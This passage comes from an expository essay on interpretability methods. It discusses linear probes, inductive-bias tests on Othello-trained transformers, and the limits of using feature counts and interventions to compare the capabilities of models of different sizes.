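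The Othello results are more surprising, because linear probes had recovered the board from an earlier network with 99.6 per cent accuracy. Vafa and colleagues' transformer usually chose legal moves, but training hardly changed its R-IB (0.71 untrained, 0.70 trained) and lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62. They found that models tended to treat different boards as the same if the legal next moves were the same. This makes sense for networks trained only to predict the next move, since further detail about the board may not help them do so.

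These results are consistent with the earlier probes. A network could represent the whole board and use it to choose moves, but rely on something else when it learns a new task. For example, its hidden states may also contain the order of the moves, and fine-tuning could make the new answers depend on that. The invented Othello tasks also gave each board a random label, and predicting that label is a much less natural use of the board than choosing a move. The test therefore measures how a model generalises after fine-tuning, and a poor score doesn't show that the feature is missing.

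Measuring a model's inductive bias has the advantage of being closer to what people usually mean by capability. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models trained on Othello games to answer natural questions, such as whether the board had more black or white discs. Models with better inductive bias scores did better on these questions.

Researchers could run a similar test on the comparison task by labelling ten of the 100 tokens as being in the upper or lower half of the order, fine-tuning a model on those labels, and testing it on the other 90. A model that used the stored order perfectly would get about five wrong on average, because the labels would leave only tokens near the middle ambiguous, while a model that did not use the order would get about 45 wrong. Comparing model sizes on this test would show whether a clearer representation helps a larger model learn a related task.

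### What follows from a higher count

If researchers use the same probe, number of labels and baselines for two models, a higher score for the larger one supports the claim that the feature is more accessible in that model to that kind of probe, for those inputs and at that point in training. This is useful for someone building a monitor that reads the feature. The higher score doesn't show that the larger model uses the feature more, or that its size caused the difference.

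Claims about whether the models use a feature require interventions on both, as the 16-bit and 32-bit addition networks show. When the smaller model usually fails the task, researchers can still test the cases it gets right, though a weak effect will be hard to detect. The feature probably accounts for part of the larger model's advantage if changing it affects both models' answers in the predicted way and removing it from both shrinks that advantage.

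The number of features confirmed by intervention is better read as a minimum. Researchers usually find candidate features with methods that favour high variance, so they may never test the weaker ones. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the effects of others, making that feature look like the only mechanism.

To attribute the difference to size, researchers need models trained comparably on the same data, preferably with several random starts for each size. Even then, the smaller model might learn the feature with much longer training or many more examples of the task.

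A count of task features does not support claims about tasks that researchers have not tested. A model that represents token order clearly may have no useful features for modular addition, let alone for finding a bug in a program.

Claims about general ability are also hard to support with feature counts, because there is no natural way to add up features from different tasks. For example, one direction for token order and five Fourier modes can't be meaningfully added to get six units of ability. Researchers would need a broad sample of tasks and a way to weight each task's features, but with such a sample they could simply test how well the models perform the tasks.
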